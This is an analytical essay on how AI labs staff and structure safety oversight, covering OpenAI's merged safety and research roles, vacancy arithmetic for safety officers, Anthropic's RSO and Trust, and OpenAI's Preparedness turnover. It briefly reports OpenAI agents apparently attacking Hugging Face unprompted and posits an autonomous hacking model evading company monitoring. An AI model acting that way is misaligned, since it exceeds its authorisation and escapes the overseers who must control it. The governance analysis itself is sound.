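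### Chen's case for putting safety inside research

OpenAI's combined post is newer and more explicit. In July 2026, as the company's head of safety systems was leaving, chief research officer Mark Chen put the safety teams under Mia Glaese. She had been vice president of research and head of alignment (the work of making models behave as their developers intend), and became vice president of research and safety. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*, counted this as the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had put its safety organisation under a research lead.

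Chen gave his reasons in a memo and a statement, which PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026) quotes from Wired. He wrote that OpenAI was training models much faster and releasing them more often, which created "bigger coordination challenges around safety today than ever before". He wanted safety staff to have an "earlier and more direct role in shaping key model, product and launch decisions".

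The point about speed is strong. A four-week safety review takes up about 15% of the cycle if the company releases a model every 26 weeks, but half of it if releases come every eight weeks. The company then has to slow its releases, shorten the review or start the review while the model is still in training. Only the last option preserves both the pace of releases and the depth of the review, and it requires safety staff to work closely with the people training the model.

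Much safety work also takes place during training. The outgoing head's responsibilities included rule-based rewards, which score a model's answers against written rules so that training encourages answers that follow them. A team separate from training could find that a model gives dangerous answers but would have to ask someone else to fix the problem. Glaese can presumably order the fix herself. She can also move researchers and computing power to safety work, while a separate head of safety would have to request them from the research department.

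The Hugging Face breach that month fits Chen's diagnosis, because safety staff who worked with the researchers daily might have realised sooner that OpenAI was underestimating the model.

But the opposite explanation fits the breach equally well. The people closest to the model misjudged it, and nobody outside the project checked their estimate in time. Bringing safety staff closer to the project would help if they had lacked information, but it might make things worse if it led them to share the researchers' optimism.

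Glaese's dual role is formally less risky than Kaplan's because OpenAI's chief executive makes the final release decisions, on the advice of the Safety Advisory Group (SAG). But the outgoing head of safety systems also oversaw tests for dangerous capabilities. If those tests stayed with the safety teams, SAG now gets much of its evidence from people who report to an executive who also has research goals.

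### Why risk managers separate the roles

Many banks and other large companies organise risk management in "three lines". The first consists of the people who take risks in their work, such as traders or product managers. The second consists of specialists who help them manage those risks, monitor what they do and challenge them. The third consists of internal auditors, who report to the board on whether the whole arrangement works. Jonas Schuett's *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2023) applies the model to AI companies, with research and product teams as the first line, risk and compliance staff as the second, and internal audit as the third.

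The argument for separating the safety and executive roles is that people who profit from a risk tend to underestimate it, even when they are honest and well informed. Someone whose pay and reputation do not depend on the project should therefore look at the same evidence. Separation also lets the board hear disagreements between research and safety. If one person heads both, that person resolves any conflict before reporting to the directors, who hear only a single view.

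The Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank supervision, advised in its 2015 governance principles that a chief risk officer should have no responsibility for revenue-earning business. It also advised against "dual hatting", in which another senior manager doubles as the risk officer, but made some allowance for small banks without enough staff to fill both jobs. Anthropic might have claimed a similar allowance in 2023, but it cannot do so now that it is preparing to list at a value of up to $2 trillion.

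The general version of the three-lines model is more permissive. The Institute of Internal Auditors' 2020 revision allows a company to combine taking risks with monitoring them, and requires only that auditors remain independent of management. By that standard, Kaplan's and Glaese's combined posts are acceptable if someone independent checks their work thoroughly.

Anthropic's provisions for such checks are uneven. It promises regular internal reviews of how it carries out the policy, but does not require the reviewers to be independent of the RSO. The annual outside review covers only procedure. Review of a Risk Report's reasoning by outside experts is the kind of check most needed when one person holds both posts, but Anthropic has to arrange it only in certain cases or when the Trust asks.

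Separation can fail too. Lehman Brothers had a chief risk officer, but its executives sidelined her and then moved her out of the post in the year before the bank collapsed in 2008. Separate risk staff can also arrive late, know less than the people they are checking and become easy to ignore, which is close to what Chen was worried about. The best answer to Chen is probably to put safety staff inside the research teams, where they can help from the start, and to give the final judgment to someone who is not responsible for research targets. This costs more, because that person needs enough expertise and staff to disagree with the researchers on technical grounds.

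### How to tell whether a combined post works

Releases may go smoothly because integration lets safety staff fix problems early, or because the conflict of interest keeps anyone from objecting. Outsiders can't tell which is happening from a run of smooth releases, so they need evidence that would differ between the two cases.

The most useful evidence would be a documented case in which the holder of a combined post delayed their own project for safety reasons, accepting a real setback, before an incident or outside pressure forced the decision. Some cases come close. In late September 2026, less than three months after the merger, OpenAI held back a new model after it did badly in safety evaluations, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI’s ‘existential risk’ to humans in its IPO filing* (2026). Two months later, Anthropic postponed training its next frontier model.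 Glaese or Kaplan could have initiated either decision, but the public accounts do not credit them. OpenAI's decision also followed a summer of security incidents, after which a separate head of safety might have obtained a delay just as easily.

Companies could publish or preserve other evidence that would help.

| Evidence | What it would look like if integration works | What it would look like if the conflict wins |
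|---|---|---|
| When safety staff first raise a concern | During training, followed by changes to the model | Just before release, or never in writing |
| Outside reviewers' findings on the same evidence | Sometimes more worried than the officer, sometimes less | Almost always more worried than the officer |
| Staff and computing power for safety before a launch | Steady or rising | Diverted to finishing the product |
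| Close calls on whether a model has crossed a threshold | Fall on both sides | Nearly always fall on the side that allows release |

Anthropic could produce the comparison with outside reviewers fairly soon. Its reviewers may publish their disagreements with a Risk Report, and the RSO and the chief executive will already have recorded their conclusion by approving it. One disagreement would mean little, since experts often differ. But if reviewers found the risk higher than the RSO did in all of eight reports, chance would be a poor explanation, because with even odds each time that would happen about once in 256 tries. The reviewers might still be too cautious, so their record would need checking too.

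Timing matters for all of this evidence. Sharma suggests that investors test whether the authority to pause a release still holds after a missed revenue target. In a good quarter, a chief science officer can delay a model by a month with little objection. The delay would be much more informative if the company were short of revenue and his own team had promised the model meant to make up the difference.

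## Who decides when a safety post is vacant

Safety officers resign, fall ill and sometimes have to recuse themselves over a conflict of interest. Fallback authority is the rule for who decides when the usual decision-maker is absent or the post is vacant. A company without such a rule has to improvise one, possibly a few weeks before a release.

A vacancy causes the most trouble in a post whose holder must approve releases, because whether a release can go ahead then depends on how the company interprets its own rule. If the holder could only advise on releases or block them, releases can continue while the post is empty.

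### What the frameworks provide for

Anthropic's current Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) has no clause on deputies, delegation, quorums, vacancies or urgent decisions. Anthropic promises in the policy to "maintain the position" of Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), so leaving the post empty for a year would arguably break the policy, but there is no deadline for filling a vacancy.

Because the policy has no rule on appointing an RSO, Anthropic could end a formal vacancy within hours by designating someone, although the new officer might need months to learn the job.

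The chief executive probably could not designate himself as RSO. Staff must be able to report suspected breaches to at least one executive who does not report to the RSO, and presumably every executive at Anthropic reports to the chief executive, directly or indirectly. But this is a side effect of a complaints clause, and the policy has no general rule against one person giving both approvals.

Some of the RSO's duties would continue during a vacancy because other people share them. Staff could still report a breach to the other executive. The chief executive, the board or the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) could still determine that a Risk Report is significantly redacted.

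The duty to interpret the policy has no such backup. The RSO would normally settle a disagreement about whether the chief executive could approve a Risk Report alone, but cannot do so while the post is vacant. The chief executive and the RSO propose amendments together, so on a strict reading, Anthropic could not add a deputy to the policy until it had appointed a new RSO.

Under OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework, the chief executive can delegate the final decision on a release, and management can decide without the Safety Advisory Group (SAG). These fallback rules are clearer than Anthropic's policy, but they favour release, since launches could continue on schedule even if half of SAG resigned. Understaffing would matter most for the few SAG rulings that are binding. Google DeepMind's description of the two councils in April 2025 gave them only advisory roles, so the company would lose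 advice if a seat were empty, but the vacancy would not hold up a launch.

Anthropic has planned for other departures in much more detail. According to The Standard, the company's October 2026 prospectus describes how the board will divide into three groups of similar size, with staggered three-year terms, once most of the co-founders have left and their special voting stock no longer exists. It also covers the possible disappearance of the Trust's own special stock. Securities lawyers consider these events because investors need to know who will control the company in ten years, but nobody outside Anthropic has a comparable reason to ask who would sign a Risk Report if the RSO resigned.

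### Two signatures and one empty post

Suppose a company's rule requires both the chief executive and the safety officer to approve every model before it ships. The officer resigns three weeks before a launch, and a proper search for her successor will take thirteen weeks. The rule does not mention vacancies, so the company's lawyers could read it in three ways.

**One signature is enough.** The lawyers might say that the rule requires approval only from those who currently hold one of the two posts, which leaves just the chief executive. He could then release the model on time. But he would have sole control over releases until the vacancy was filled, so he would have little reason to hurry the search. He might also miss a danger that the officer would have noticed.

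This reading also gives the chief executive more reason to dismiss an officer. In the earlier example, where a dismissal cost as much as a four-week delay, he gained by dismissing an officer who demanded a delay of more than five weeks. An empty post is even better for him than a sympathetic successor, because nobody is there to refuse. The probability of approval rises from 80% to 100%, so he gains from a dismissal if the officer demands more than four weeks.

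**A deputy signs.** The model ships on time only if the deputy agrees, so some of the officer's power passes to whoever chose the deputy. If the company named her a year ago, nobody can have picked her for her views on this model, but if the chief executive picks her after the resignation, he can choose someone he expects to sign. The result may then be much the same as if he had signed alone. The company also has to pay for a good deputy all year. She might spend a day a week following the tests and reading past decisions, even though nobody would need her in most weeks.

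**Nothing is approved.** The launch waits for the new officer and slips by ten weeks. If each week of delay costs $20 million, the vacancy costs $200 million. The departing officer can therefore hold up the launch by resigning, even if nobody would have listened to her objections. The chief executive still has influence if he chooses her successor. A hasty five-week search would cut the delay to two weeks and save $160 million, so the company would be under pressure to take the first candidate who seemed acceptable.

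A standstill can also make people less safe, for example when the new model would replace a more dangerous one that customers already use. An exception for safety fixes would help, but someone would have to decide what counts as a safety fix, and that would normally be the officer's job.

Under any of these readings, a company can still stop during a vacancy. A rule that requires approval to go ahead does not require approval to pause, so the chief executive could still withdraw a model that had started attacking other companies' computers. The vacancy can delay an urgent release, but it should not delay an urgent shutdown as long as the staff on duty know that they may act.

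Anthropic's wording fits the standstill best. The policy says that the chief executive and the RSO "will make the ultimate determination", which is hard to reconcile with one of them acting alone. But it also requires a Risk Report every three to six months. If the RSO resigned five months after the last report and the post stayed empty for two months, then on a strict reading Anthropic could neither approve the next report nor skip it without breaking its own rules. With no RSO in post, the chief executive would probably decide which requirement to relax. He might well ask the board to approve the report in the RSO's place, which would be sensible but voluntary.

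### How often a required person is missing

If people stay in a post for an average time *t*, and the post then stays empty for an average time *g*, it is empty for this share of the time:

*g* / (*t* + *g*)

An officer who stays for two years and takes six months to replace leaves the post empty 20% of the time, since 6 / (24 + 6) = 0.2. An officer who stays for only one year must be replaced within three months to keep the vacancy rate that low. At OpenAI, people have often held the preparedness post for only months. With an average tenure of nine months, even a three-month gap would leave a post empty a quarter of the time.

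Requiring a second signature makes a decision harder to abuse, but the decision can then stall when either signatory's post is vacant. If each post is empty 20% of the time and the vacancies are independent, at least one is empty 36% of the time (1 − 0.8 × 0.8). A company rarely lacks a chief executive, so for a pair like Anthropic's chief executive and safety officer, the figure would be close to 20%, the vacancy rate of the safety post alone.

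A committee copes much better. If five seats are each empty 20% of the time and three members make a quorum, the committee falls short only when three or more seats are empty at once. The chance of this is

10 × 0.2³ × 0.8² + 5 × 0.2⁴ × 0.8 + 0.2⁵ ≈ 0.058,

or about 6%. (The 10 and the 5 count the ways of choosing which three or which four seats are empty.) The committee is more reliable than any of its members.

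These calculations assume that one person's departure doesn't make another's more or less likely. A reorganisation can violate this assumption by removing an officer, her deputy and several committee members in the same week. The table shows what happens if the typical seat is still empty 20% of the time, but some or all of that time comes from reorganisations that empty every seat at once. In the middle column, all seats are empty together for a tenth of the time, and during the rest each is independently empty one-ninth of the time.

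| Who must be available | Independent vacancies | Half the empty time from shared reorganisations | All of it from shared reorganisations |
|---|---|---|---|
| One officer | Missing 20% of the time | 20% | 20% |
| Two officers, both needed | 36% | 29% | 20% |
| An officer or her deputy | 4% | 11% | 20% |
| Three members out of five | 6% | 11% | 20% |
| Any one of four people or bodies | 0.2% | 10% | 20% |

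Reorganisations that vacate several posts at once remove most of the benefit of having a deputy or a committee. When every vacancy is shared, a committee of five is no more reliable than one person. The two-signature rule does slightly better than before because its two vacancies now overlap, but it was the least reliable arrangement to begin with.

A deputy is therefore most useful when she works in a different part of the company from the officer and reports to someone else. This may be hard to arrange because the people who know the officer's work best are usually on the officer's own team. In July 2026, OpenAI's head of safety systems was leaving just as the company moved the safety teams into research, which shows how easily a departure and a reorganization can coincide.

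Average figures can also obscure when a post was vacant. If an officer resigns because she disagrees with a launch, the post might be filled 95% of the time over five years and still be empty for the decision for which the company most needed it. A developer that wants to know whether its safeguard still works when people leave should therefore count the important decisions made during vacancies as well as the months the post was empty.

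### What an acting officer can do

An acting officer fills a post until the company names a permanent holder. Companies often choose someone from the previous officer's team, who already knows the models and staff and can start the same day.

An acting safety officer can do a good job when the rules are clear. If a report lacks a required section on cyberattacks, she can send it back. If her predecessor kept a log of past rulings, she can apply them to similar cases, and colleagues will find it hard to accuse her of inventing new standards. She can also keep the tests running so that the permanent officer doesn't inherit a three-month gap in the evidence.

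An acting officer is in a weaker position than a permanent one when a decision is both expensive and open to argument. A chief executive has to dismiss a permanent officer and explain why, but he can remove an acting officer just by announcing the permanent replacement everyone has been expecting. If replacing her costs the company as much as a one-week delay, and the replacement is 80% likely to approve the release, the chief executive gains by ending her temporary appointment once she demands a delay of more than about nine days (1 / 0.8 = 1.25 weeks). A permanent officer in the earlier example could demand five weeks.

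An interim appointee's ambitions can also affect her rulings. If she wants the permanent job and the chief executive will decide who gets it, each difficult ruling can affect her chances. Someone who doesn't want the job can be blunter. A respected researcher a few months from retirement might refuse a launch that an ambitious deputy would allow. But she may also avoid decisions that would bind her successor, such as a ruling that a new kind of model falls under the strictest safeguards. Managers who dislike her rulings can also wait for her to leave.

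Acting and permanent officers differ less when neither has much protection. Anthropic's policy gives its Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) no fixed term and no protection from dismissal, so an acting RSO would have the same written powers as a permanent one and only somewhat less security. But Jared Kaplan, a founder who became RSO in 2024, has a standing in the company that a temporary replacement would almost certainly lack. The chief executive would therefore find a replacement much easier to overrule, even if the policy stayed the same.

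Temporary cover also tends to last, because the search for a permanent officer seems less urgent each month that someone fills the post and launches continue. Some legal systems limit how long an acting official may serve, partly for this reason.

### The empty seat on Anthropic's Trust

A recent vacancy arose on Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a small body with powers of approval. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes five financially disinterested members. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reports that the revised prospectus of November 2026 still provides for five independent trustees.

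Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the Supreme Court of California, became a trustee on 21 January 2026. He left in August to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer, in charge of its policy work and government relations. Anthropic said the Trust would choose his successor "under its normal process" and gave no date.

Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, reported on 21 October that Stubbs had filled one of two open seats and that Cuéllar's was still open. The other trustees were Neil Buddy Shah (the chair), Richard Fontaine and Ben Bernanke. If both seats were already open in August, the Trust had only three members for most of the next two to three months.

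Anthropic's *Announcements* list no new trustee between 26 October, when the prospectus was filed, and 10 November, so Cuéllar's seat was probably still empty on 10 November. It would then have been empty for 71 to 101 days, depending on when in August he left, or roughly a quarter to a third of the time since his appointment. One seat over ten months is far too small a sample to estimate an average, but it suggests that the 20% in the calculations above is not extreme.

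The vacancy came at an awkward time. On 10 November, Anthropic announced that it had met its threshold for automated AI research, which made it more likely that the company would soon need an outside review. The Trust must approve the reviewers for such a review. It might also have to approve a Risk Report if the case for going ahead relied heavily on marginal risk.

The RSP does not specify how many trustees must agree for the Trust to approve something. The Trust's own rules presumably do, and the threshold can determine whether vacancies make approval harder or easier. If approval takes a majority of all five seats and only three trustees are serving, all three must agree, so each has a veto. If it takes a majority of serving trustees, two of those three can approve a Risk Report that would need three votes with every seat filled. With four trustees, both rules require three votes, so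 a 2–2 split means no approval.

The remaining trustees also choose the new ones. The blogger loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, quotes Anthropic as saying that trustees serve one-year terms and elect their successors. If there are three trustees, two who agree could perhaps shape the membership for years. Outsiders can do little to hurry them. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) explains that the Trust is a "purpose trust", which trustees manage for a purpose rather than for beneficiaries, so no beneficiary has a personal interest in getting a seat filled.

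Cuéllar's new job also raises a question about recusal, the practice of staying out of decisions in which one has a personal interest. Trustees are supposed to be independent of management, and a trustee who is discussing a senior job with management is less independent. In its announcement, Anthropic does not say when the discussions began, whether he took part in Trust business during them, or whether trustees must wait before joining the company. He may have stepped aside early, which would have left the Trust short of a member before the seat was officially empty.

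A successor may not have the same knowledge as Cuéllar. He had co-led California's working group on frontier AI, and his judicial opinions dealt with technology and privacy. Stubbs has led large scientific projects and advises the American government on defence and technology. He may be just as good a trustee, but he will probably notice different weaknesses in a Risk Report.

Anthropic's board also had a vacancy in the same period, which may have mattered more. According to loops, the board had seven seats in early October, four of which the Trust could fill. One of those four had been empty since Jay Kreps resigned in May. That left three directors elected by the Trust and three elected by shareholders, including Dario and Daniela Amodei. The chief executive could break a tied vote if he was a director and had no conflict of interest in the matter.

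With all seven seats filled, the Trust's directors could outvote the other three by 4–3. With one of the Trust's seats empty, the same disagreement would have ended in a 3–3 tie, and the chief executive would have decided. Directors do not always vote in blocs, and there is no public sign that such a tie occurred. The Trust could have restored its majority at any time by electing one more director, but by 7 October it had gone about five months without doing so. Loops thought the Trust should "really get on filling that vacant seat".

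The stock-market listing may not remove this weakness. Under the terms in Anthropic's prospectus, the Trust will elect directors to a majority of the board's authorised seats, but those directors will have a majority of the votes only while enough of the Trust's seats are filled.

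## How OpenAI's preparedness and safety posts changed hands, 2023 to 2026

OpenAI has had three Heads of Preparedness since it published its first Preparedness Framework in December 2023. None of them ran the work for much more than eight months, and for more than ten months in 2025 and early 2026 nobody held the title. Journalists covered most of these changes, so we can usually tell who was in charge the day after each departure.

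Sam Altman, the chief executive, has had the final say over releases throughout, with advice from the Safety Advisory Group (SAG). But responsibility for running the tests, directing the staff and preparing the evidence has changed hands.

| Period | Head of Preparedness | Others who ran or oversaw the work |
|---|---|---|
| December 2023 to July 2024 | Aleksander Madry | SAG, chair not public |
| July 2024 to March 2025 | Joaquin Quiñonero Candela | Lilian Weng, jointly, until November 2024; Tejal Patwardhan, day to day |
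| March 2025 to February 2026 | Nobody | Sandhini Agarwal, chair of SAG; several separate teams |
| February to July 2026 | Dylan Scandinaro | Johannes Heidecke, head of safety systems, until July |
| Since the end of July 2026 | Unclear | Saachi Jain, head of safety, with a research lead for each risk area |

### Madry's reassignment

Madry, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, led the Preparedness team from the start. In July 2024 Altman announced that Madry was working on a new research project and that two executives, Candela and Weng, were taking over "as part of unifying our safety work". Reuters, citing The Information, reported that the researcher Tejal Patwardhan would manage much of the team's work.

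This handover was good compared with later ones. Two executives were already running the team when the news came out, and a third person knew its daily work. When Weng left OpenAI in November, Candela was already in place.

The people who took over Madry's duties may not have gained his influence. Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* quotes a former senior employee who recalls that Madry was at one point the only person in a safety-focused role "who was empowered at all". This is one anonymous opinion, but if it is right, the team lost some influence in the handover even though it still had leaders.

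The committee above the team was losing people too. OpenAI set up its Safety and Security Committee (SSC) in May 2024 with both directors and staff as members. Obsolete names six original members, including Altman, Madry and Weng, and found that only two still had the same or similar roles by April 2025. Zico Kolter, a board member and professor at Carnegie Mellon University, had become chair in September 2024, but few people remained who had overseen the framework in its first months and knew how OpenAI had applied it.

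### When Candela left, and how long the post was empty

Candela's exit is harder to date. He wrote on LinkedIn that he had become an intern on a healthcare team "three weeks ago". Obsolete reported this the next day, a few hours after OpenAI published its revised framework, dated 15 April 2025. He must therefore have written the post on 14 April and left the job around 24 March.

Other accounts point to different dates. SiliconANGLE (2025) wrote in December that Candela had moved to lead recruiting earlier that year, leaving preparedness without a dedicated permanent head. This suggests that the gap began with his move. Rogelberg (2025), in *OpenAI is hiring a ‘head of preparedness’ with a $550,000 salary*, did not mention Candela and called Madry the previous head.

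A speaker biography on the page for OpenAI's *Careers at the Frontier* (2025), an event recording posted on 25 July, reconciles most of this. Candela was Head of Preparedness, then spent three months as an intern writing code every day, and then became Head of Recruiting. The move to the internship left the preparedness post empty. The internship would have ended in late June.

Altman named Scandinaro on 3 February 2026 (Tang, 2026, *OpenAI fills safety job listed at $555,000 with hire from rival Anthropic*), ending the gap after 316 days. Indian newspapers give the date as 4 February because of the time difference.

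We calculate the share over the 1,066 days from 18 December 2023, when OpenAI published the first framework, which created the Preparedness team, to 18 November 2026, when it last described its review process. The result depends mainly on whether Scandinaro is still the head.

| Assumption | Days without a named head | Share of 1,066 days |
|---|---|---|
| Candela left on 24 March 2025 and Scandinaro still holds the title | 316 | 30% |
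| As above, but Scandinaro stopped being head on 31 July 2026 | 426 | 40% |
| Candela stayed head until 25 July 2025 and Scandinaro still holds the title | 193 | 18% |
| Candela was only a stand-in, so the post was empty from 23 July 2024 until February 2026 | 560 | 53% |

The last two rows are hard to defend because the 18% figure counts Candela as head while he was an intern in another department, and the 53% figure contradicts OpenAI's biography of him. If "three weeks ago" is off by a week, the result changes by less than one percentage point. The post has therefore had no named head for 30% to 40% of its existence, well above the 20% used in the earlier examples of how vacancies affect a safeguard.

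### Who assessed models during the gap

OpenAI kept testing and reviewing models while the post was empty. A spokesperson told Obsolete in April 2025 that the company had brought "all governance" under SAG and divided the preparedness work among several teams working on areas such as capabilities, evaluations and safety mitigations.

Sandhini Agarwal, who had worked at OpenAI for five years, chaired SAG. She had led the group for two months by then, so she took over in about mid-February, some five weeks before Candela left. The spokesperson said she was "functionally heading up all of the governance work", including judgments about which safeguards a model needed. The most important part of Candela's job had therefore already passed to her when he left.

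The spokesperson also said that SAG's leadership rotated on one-year terms. If Agarwal served one term, it ended around February 2026, about when Scandinaro arrived. OpenAI does not seem to have said publicly who has chaired the group since then.

The safety reports that OpenAI publishes with major models give some idea of what the company assessed in these months:

- In April 2025, SAG reviewed the test results for the reasoning models o3 and o4-mini and determined that neither reached the High threshold in any of the framework's three areas.
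- In July, OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, a system that can use a computer to carry out tasks, as High for biological and chemical risk. It had not put any earlier model at that level.
- In August, OpenAI trained a version of its open model gpt-oss-120b to be as dangerous as possible in biology and cybersecurity. SAG concluded that even this version fell short of High.

In its April framework, OpenAI had written that its most advanced models could not yet pose severe risks in areas like biology, even without safeguards, although it expected that to change soon. Until the July decision, the company had mostly had to measure what its models could do. After it, OpenAI also had to show that its safeguards worked, and it began doing so with no Head of Preparedness.

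GPT-4.1 is a less reassuring case. OpenAI released it on 14 April 2025 without a safety report, saying that it was not a frontier model. No public document shows whether SAG agreed that the framework did not cover it, or whether anyone asked.

The vacancy does not explain every such lapse. Earlier in 2025, while Candela was still in the post, OpenAI released its research tool Deep Research weeks before the accompanying safety report. The Financial Times reported in April that the company had cut the time for safety tests from months to days, and some of that change probably happened under Candela. OpenAI replied that its practices "continue to be really rigorous".

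The published reports are also limited as evidence. OpenAI says in them that a review took place, but they don't show how closely SAG questioned the testers or what it would have asked for with another month. A former employee told Obsolete that safety procedures were so compartmentalised that it was hard to tell from inside what the company had promised or who was working on it. Dividing the work among several teams would probably make that worse.

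The vacancy may have most harmed work that isn't tied to a model launch. In an update for the Paris AI summit in February 2025, OpenAI (2025) described the Preparedness team's job as identifying, *forecasting* and quantifying dangerous capabilities. A committee that meets when a model is ready for review can judge that model, but it is less likely to notice in May that the company will need a new kind of cyber test by November, and to find people to build it. If nobody did this planning in 2025, the reports on that year's models would look much the same.

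### The search for a successor

Altman announced on 27 December 2025 that OpenAI was hiring a Head of Preparedness. The advertised salary was $555,000 a year plus equity. Altman warned applicants that they would "jump into the deep end pretty much immediately".

He named Scandinaro 38 days later. The public search covered only 12% of the time the post was vacant, so difficulty finding a candidate is a poor explanation for the rest, unless OpenAI had been looking privately. The company may have thought for most of 2025 that SAG and the separate teams were enough.

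The risk of cyberattacks could have changed OpenAI's mind. On 10 December, a little over two weeks before Altman's post, the company said it was planning as though its new models could reach the High level (Coulton, 2025, *OpenAI*, Bloomberg). It also announced the Frontier Risk Council, an advisory group of experienced cyber defenders. In his post, Altman mentioned cybersecurity first among the problems the new head would work on.

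Scandinaro came from Anthropic, where he had been on the technical staff since May 2025. Before that, he spent nearly three years as a product manager at Google DeepMind, working on synthetic data for its Gemini models, according to Mint's *'Things to move fast'*. The post was vacant, so nobody could hand it over to him. He could have asked Candela, who was still at OpenAI, but Candela's knowledge of the job was ten months old, and OpenAI had rewritten its framework since.

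Altman said that Scandinaro would "lead our efforts to prepare for and mitigate these severe risks" and that the two would work closely on changes across the whole company. This strong public endorsement gave the post no written powers. On the first day, Scandinaro's authority depended entirely on the staff OpenAI assigned to him and the attention Altman gave him.

OpenAI launched a new coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, on 5 February, two days after Altman had named him to the post. The Decoder noted in its report on his appointment that the model had received a "high" rating for cyber risk. He had no time to influence this first big decision, so other people must have done nearly all of the assessment.

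### Heidecke's departure

The safety organisation around Scandinaro changed next. Stan reported on 11 July 2026 that Heidecke, the head of safety systems, was leaving. He had probably been the "safety organization leader" with whom SAG was supposed to work for much of the 2025 gap, when there was no Head of Preparedness, so OpenAI was losing one of the people who had kept the process going.

Two people took over parts of Heidecke's job. Mia Glaese became vice president of research and safety. Engadget's Jackson Chen described this position as a replacement for Heidecke's in *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* (2026). Saachi Jain took charge of the safety teams on an interim basis. By 18 August OpenAI was calling Jain "our head of safety", without the word "interim". OpenAI may have made her appointment permanent, or a spokesperson may have shortened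 the title.

OpenAI's safety teams were changing leaders while its models were attacking another company. OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face incident dates the attack to 11–13 July, and the company did not work out until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. There is no evidence that the handover delayed the discovery, but an interim head in her first days would have had to rely heavily on others to know which models were running and who was watching them.

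The Head of Preparedness and the Head of Safety Systems are among those who may propose updates to OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026, according to a summary in Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*. By August, one of the two had left and the other had reportedly moved to different work. The general counsel and the chief information security officer are also on the list, so they could still propose updates.

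### Did OpenAI disband the Preparedness team?

On 17 August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the Preparedness team at the end of July and divided its responsibilities among senior staff in existing teams, with separate people in charge of biological and cyber risk. Engadget relayed the report in *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process* (Dent, 2026). Constantin added that nobody appeared to have lost a job, but no single team now had the whole picture.

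OpenAI denied the report. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson told Constantin, and the company gave ETV Bharat the same statement (*OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team*, 2026). OpenAI said its research leads for the framework's three risk areas all reported to Jain. Constantin put the denial at the top of her article and acknowledged her outlet should have asked for comment before publishing. The Financial Times has not withdrawn its story.

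Constantin points out that OpenAI does not dispute the assignment of biological and cyber risk to senior staff in existing teams. But the two sides disagree about whether the people doing this work still form a team.

OpenAI's denial deserves some weight because it was on the record and specific. If the three leads did not report to Jain, dozens of employees would know. The company had also divided the preparedness work among several teams in 2025 and then hired someone to lead it again, so dividing the work does not necessarily end the team permanently.

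However, the spokesperson did not say who led the team, if anyone, or how many people were in it. OpenAI has also closed such groups before. Adnkronos' *OpenAI scioglie il team che si occupa delle IA ribelli* lists Superalignment, AGI Readiness and, at the start of 2026, Mission Alignment. Most likely, the Preparedness team survives as a name for several groups with a common boss, and no longer as a unit with its own leader.

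Scandinaro's position supports this reading. Adnkronos, citing the Financial Times, reported that he was staying at OpenAI and would concentrate on the implications of AI that can improve itself, which matches one of the three areas in OpenAI's statement. He may have become the research lead for self-improvement, which would mean he now oversees one area instead of all three and reports to Jain. But OpenAI has not confirmed this, and there seems to be no later public account of his title. The 40% vacancy figure is therefore more likely to be right than the 30% figure.

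Someone has to notice dangers that don't fit within one lead's area. OpenAI's 2025 framework describes a model that is good at hacking and can also work for long periods without human direction. Such a model might get around the company's monitoring, and OpenAI could then lose its ability to track any other risk. The cyber lead would presumably test the hacking, but the framework treats long-range autonomy as a separate research subject, outside the three areas that have a lead. The Hugging Face attack was a danger of this kind, since nobody had told OpenAI's agents to carry it out.

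By OpenAI's account, Jain is best placed to bring the evidence together. But she also manages the rest of OpenAI's safety work, and Glaese, presumably her superior, has research goals as well. A Head of Preparedness would have had more time for this task.

### Threshold decisions without an established head

OpenAI's decisions since 2025 do not show that its judgment worsens whenever the post is empty. Three times it reached the more cautious conclusion about a model without an established Head of Preparedness. It first treated a model as High for biological risk during the long vacancy, first treated one as High for cyber risk two days after naming Scandinaro, and first placed one, Astra, at the Critical level on 1 September 2026, a month after the reported disbanding. It made its best-known underestimate of a model, before the Hugging Face attack, while Scandinaro held the post.

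These four cases are evidence against the simplest worry about key-person dependence, that assessments stop when the head leaves. But they are far too few to suggest that OpenAI does better without a head, and outsiders can't count the dangerous models that a reviewer wrongly passed.

One explanation is that people in less senior roles stayed. David Robinson wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches and spent three and a half years at the company, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*. He must have been there under Madry, Candela and Scandinaro, and through the long gap between the last two. If the reports kept appearing partly because he knew how to produce them, his departure could matter more than a change of leader.

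He announced in an Atlantic essay on 3 October 2026 that he had quit. He argued that AI companies were not being "nearly careful enough" and that OpenAI moved too quickly from one launch to the next. He wanted AI developers to work more like nuclear power plants, with backup systems that catch human errors. OpenAI responded that it kept strengthening its safety and security practices.

### What "may be reviewed" leaves open

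At every stage from research onwards, not only before release, OpenAI decides whether the combined protections are good enough for what the model can do. In its post of 18 November 2026, the company wrote that these determinations "may be reviewed" with SAG.

The generous reading is that SAG now has more to review. The 2025 framework requires it to review each covered deployment, and the new process also involves many decisions during training. If a company made 30 decisions about sandboxes and monitoring before releasing a model, it would be reasonable to send SAG the release and five of the hardest earlier decisions. "May" would then describe the other 25, and SAG would still have to review the release.

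On a less generous reading, the release itself has become optional. Someone would then have to choose which cases SAG sees, and OpenAI has not said who. If Jain or Glaese chose the cases, SAG would depend on the executives whose work it is supposed to examine. They could keep a difficult case from SAG without rejecting its advice.

The phrase "reviewed with" is also weaker than "reviewed by". It could mean an independent assessment, or a meeting where the safety teams present a conclusion and SAG's members comment on it. Read literally, the word "may" also applies to the SSC, because OpenAI wrote in the same sentence that its determinations may be "overseen by" that committee.

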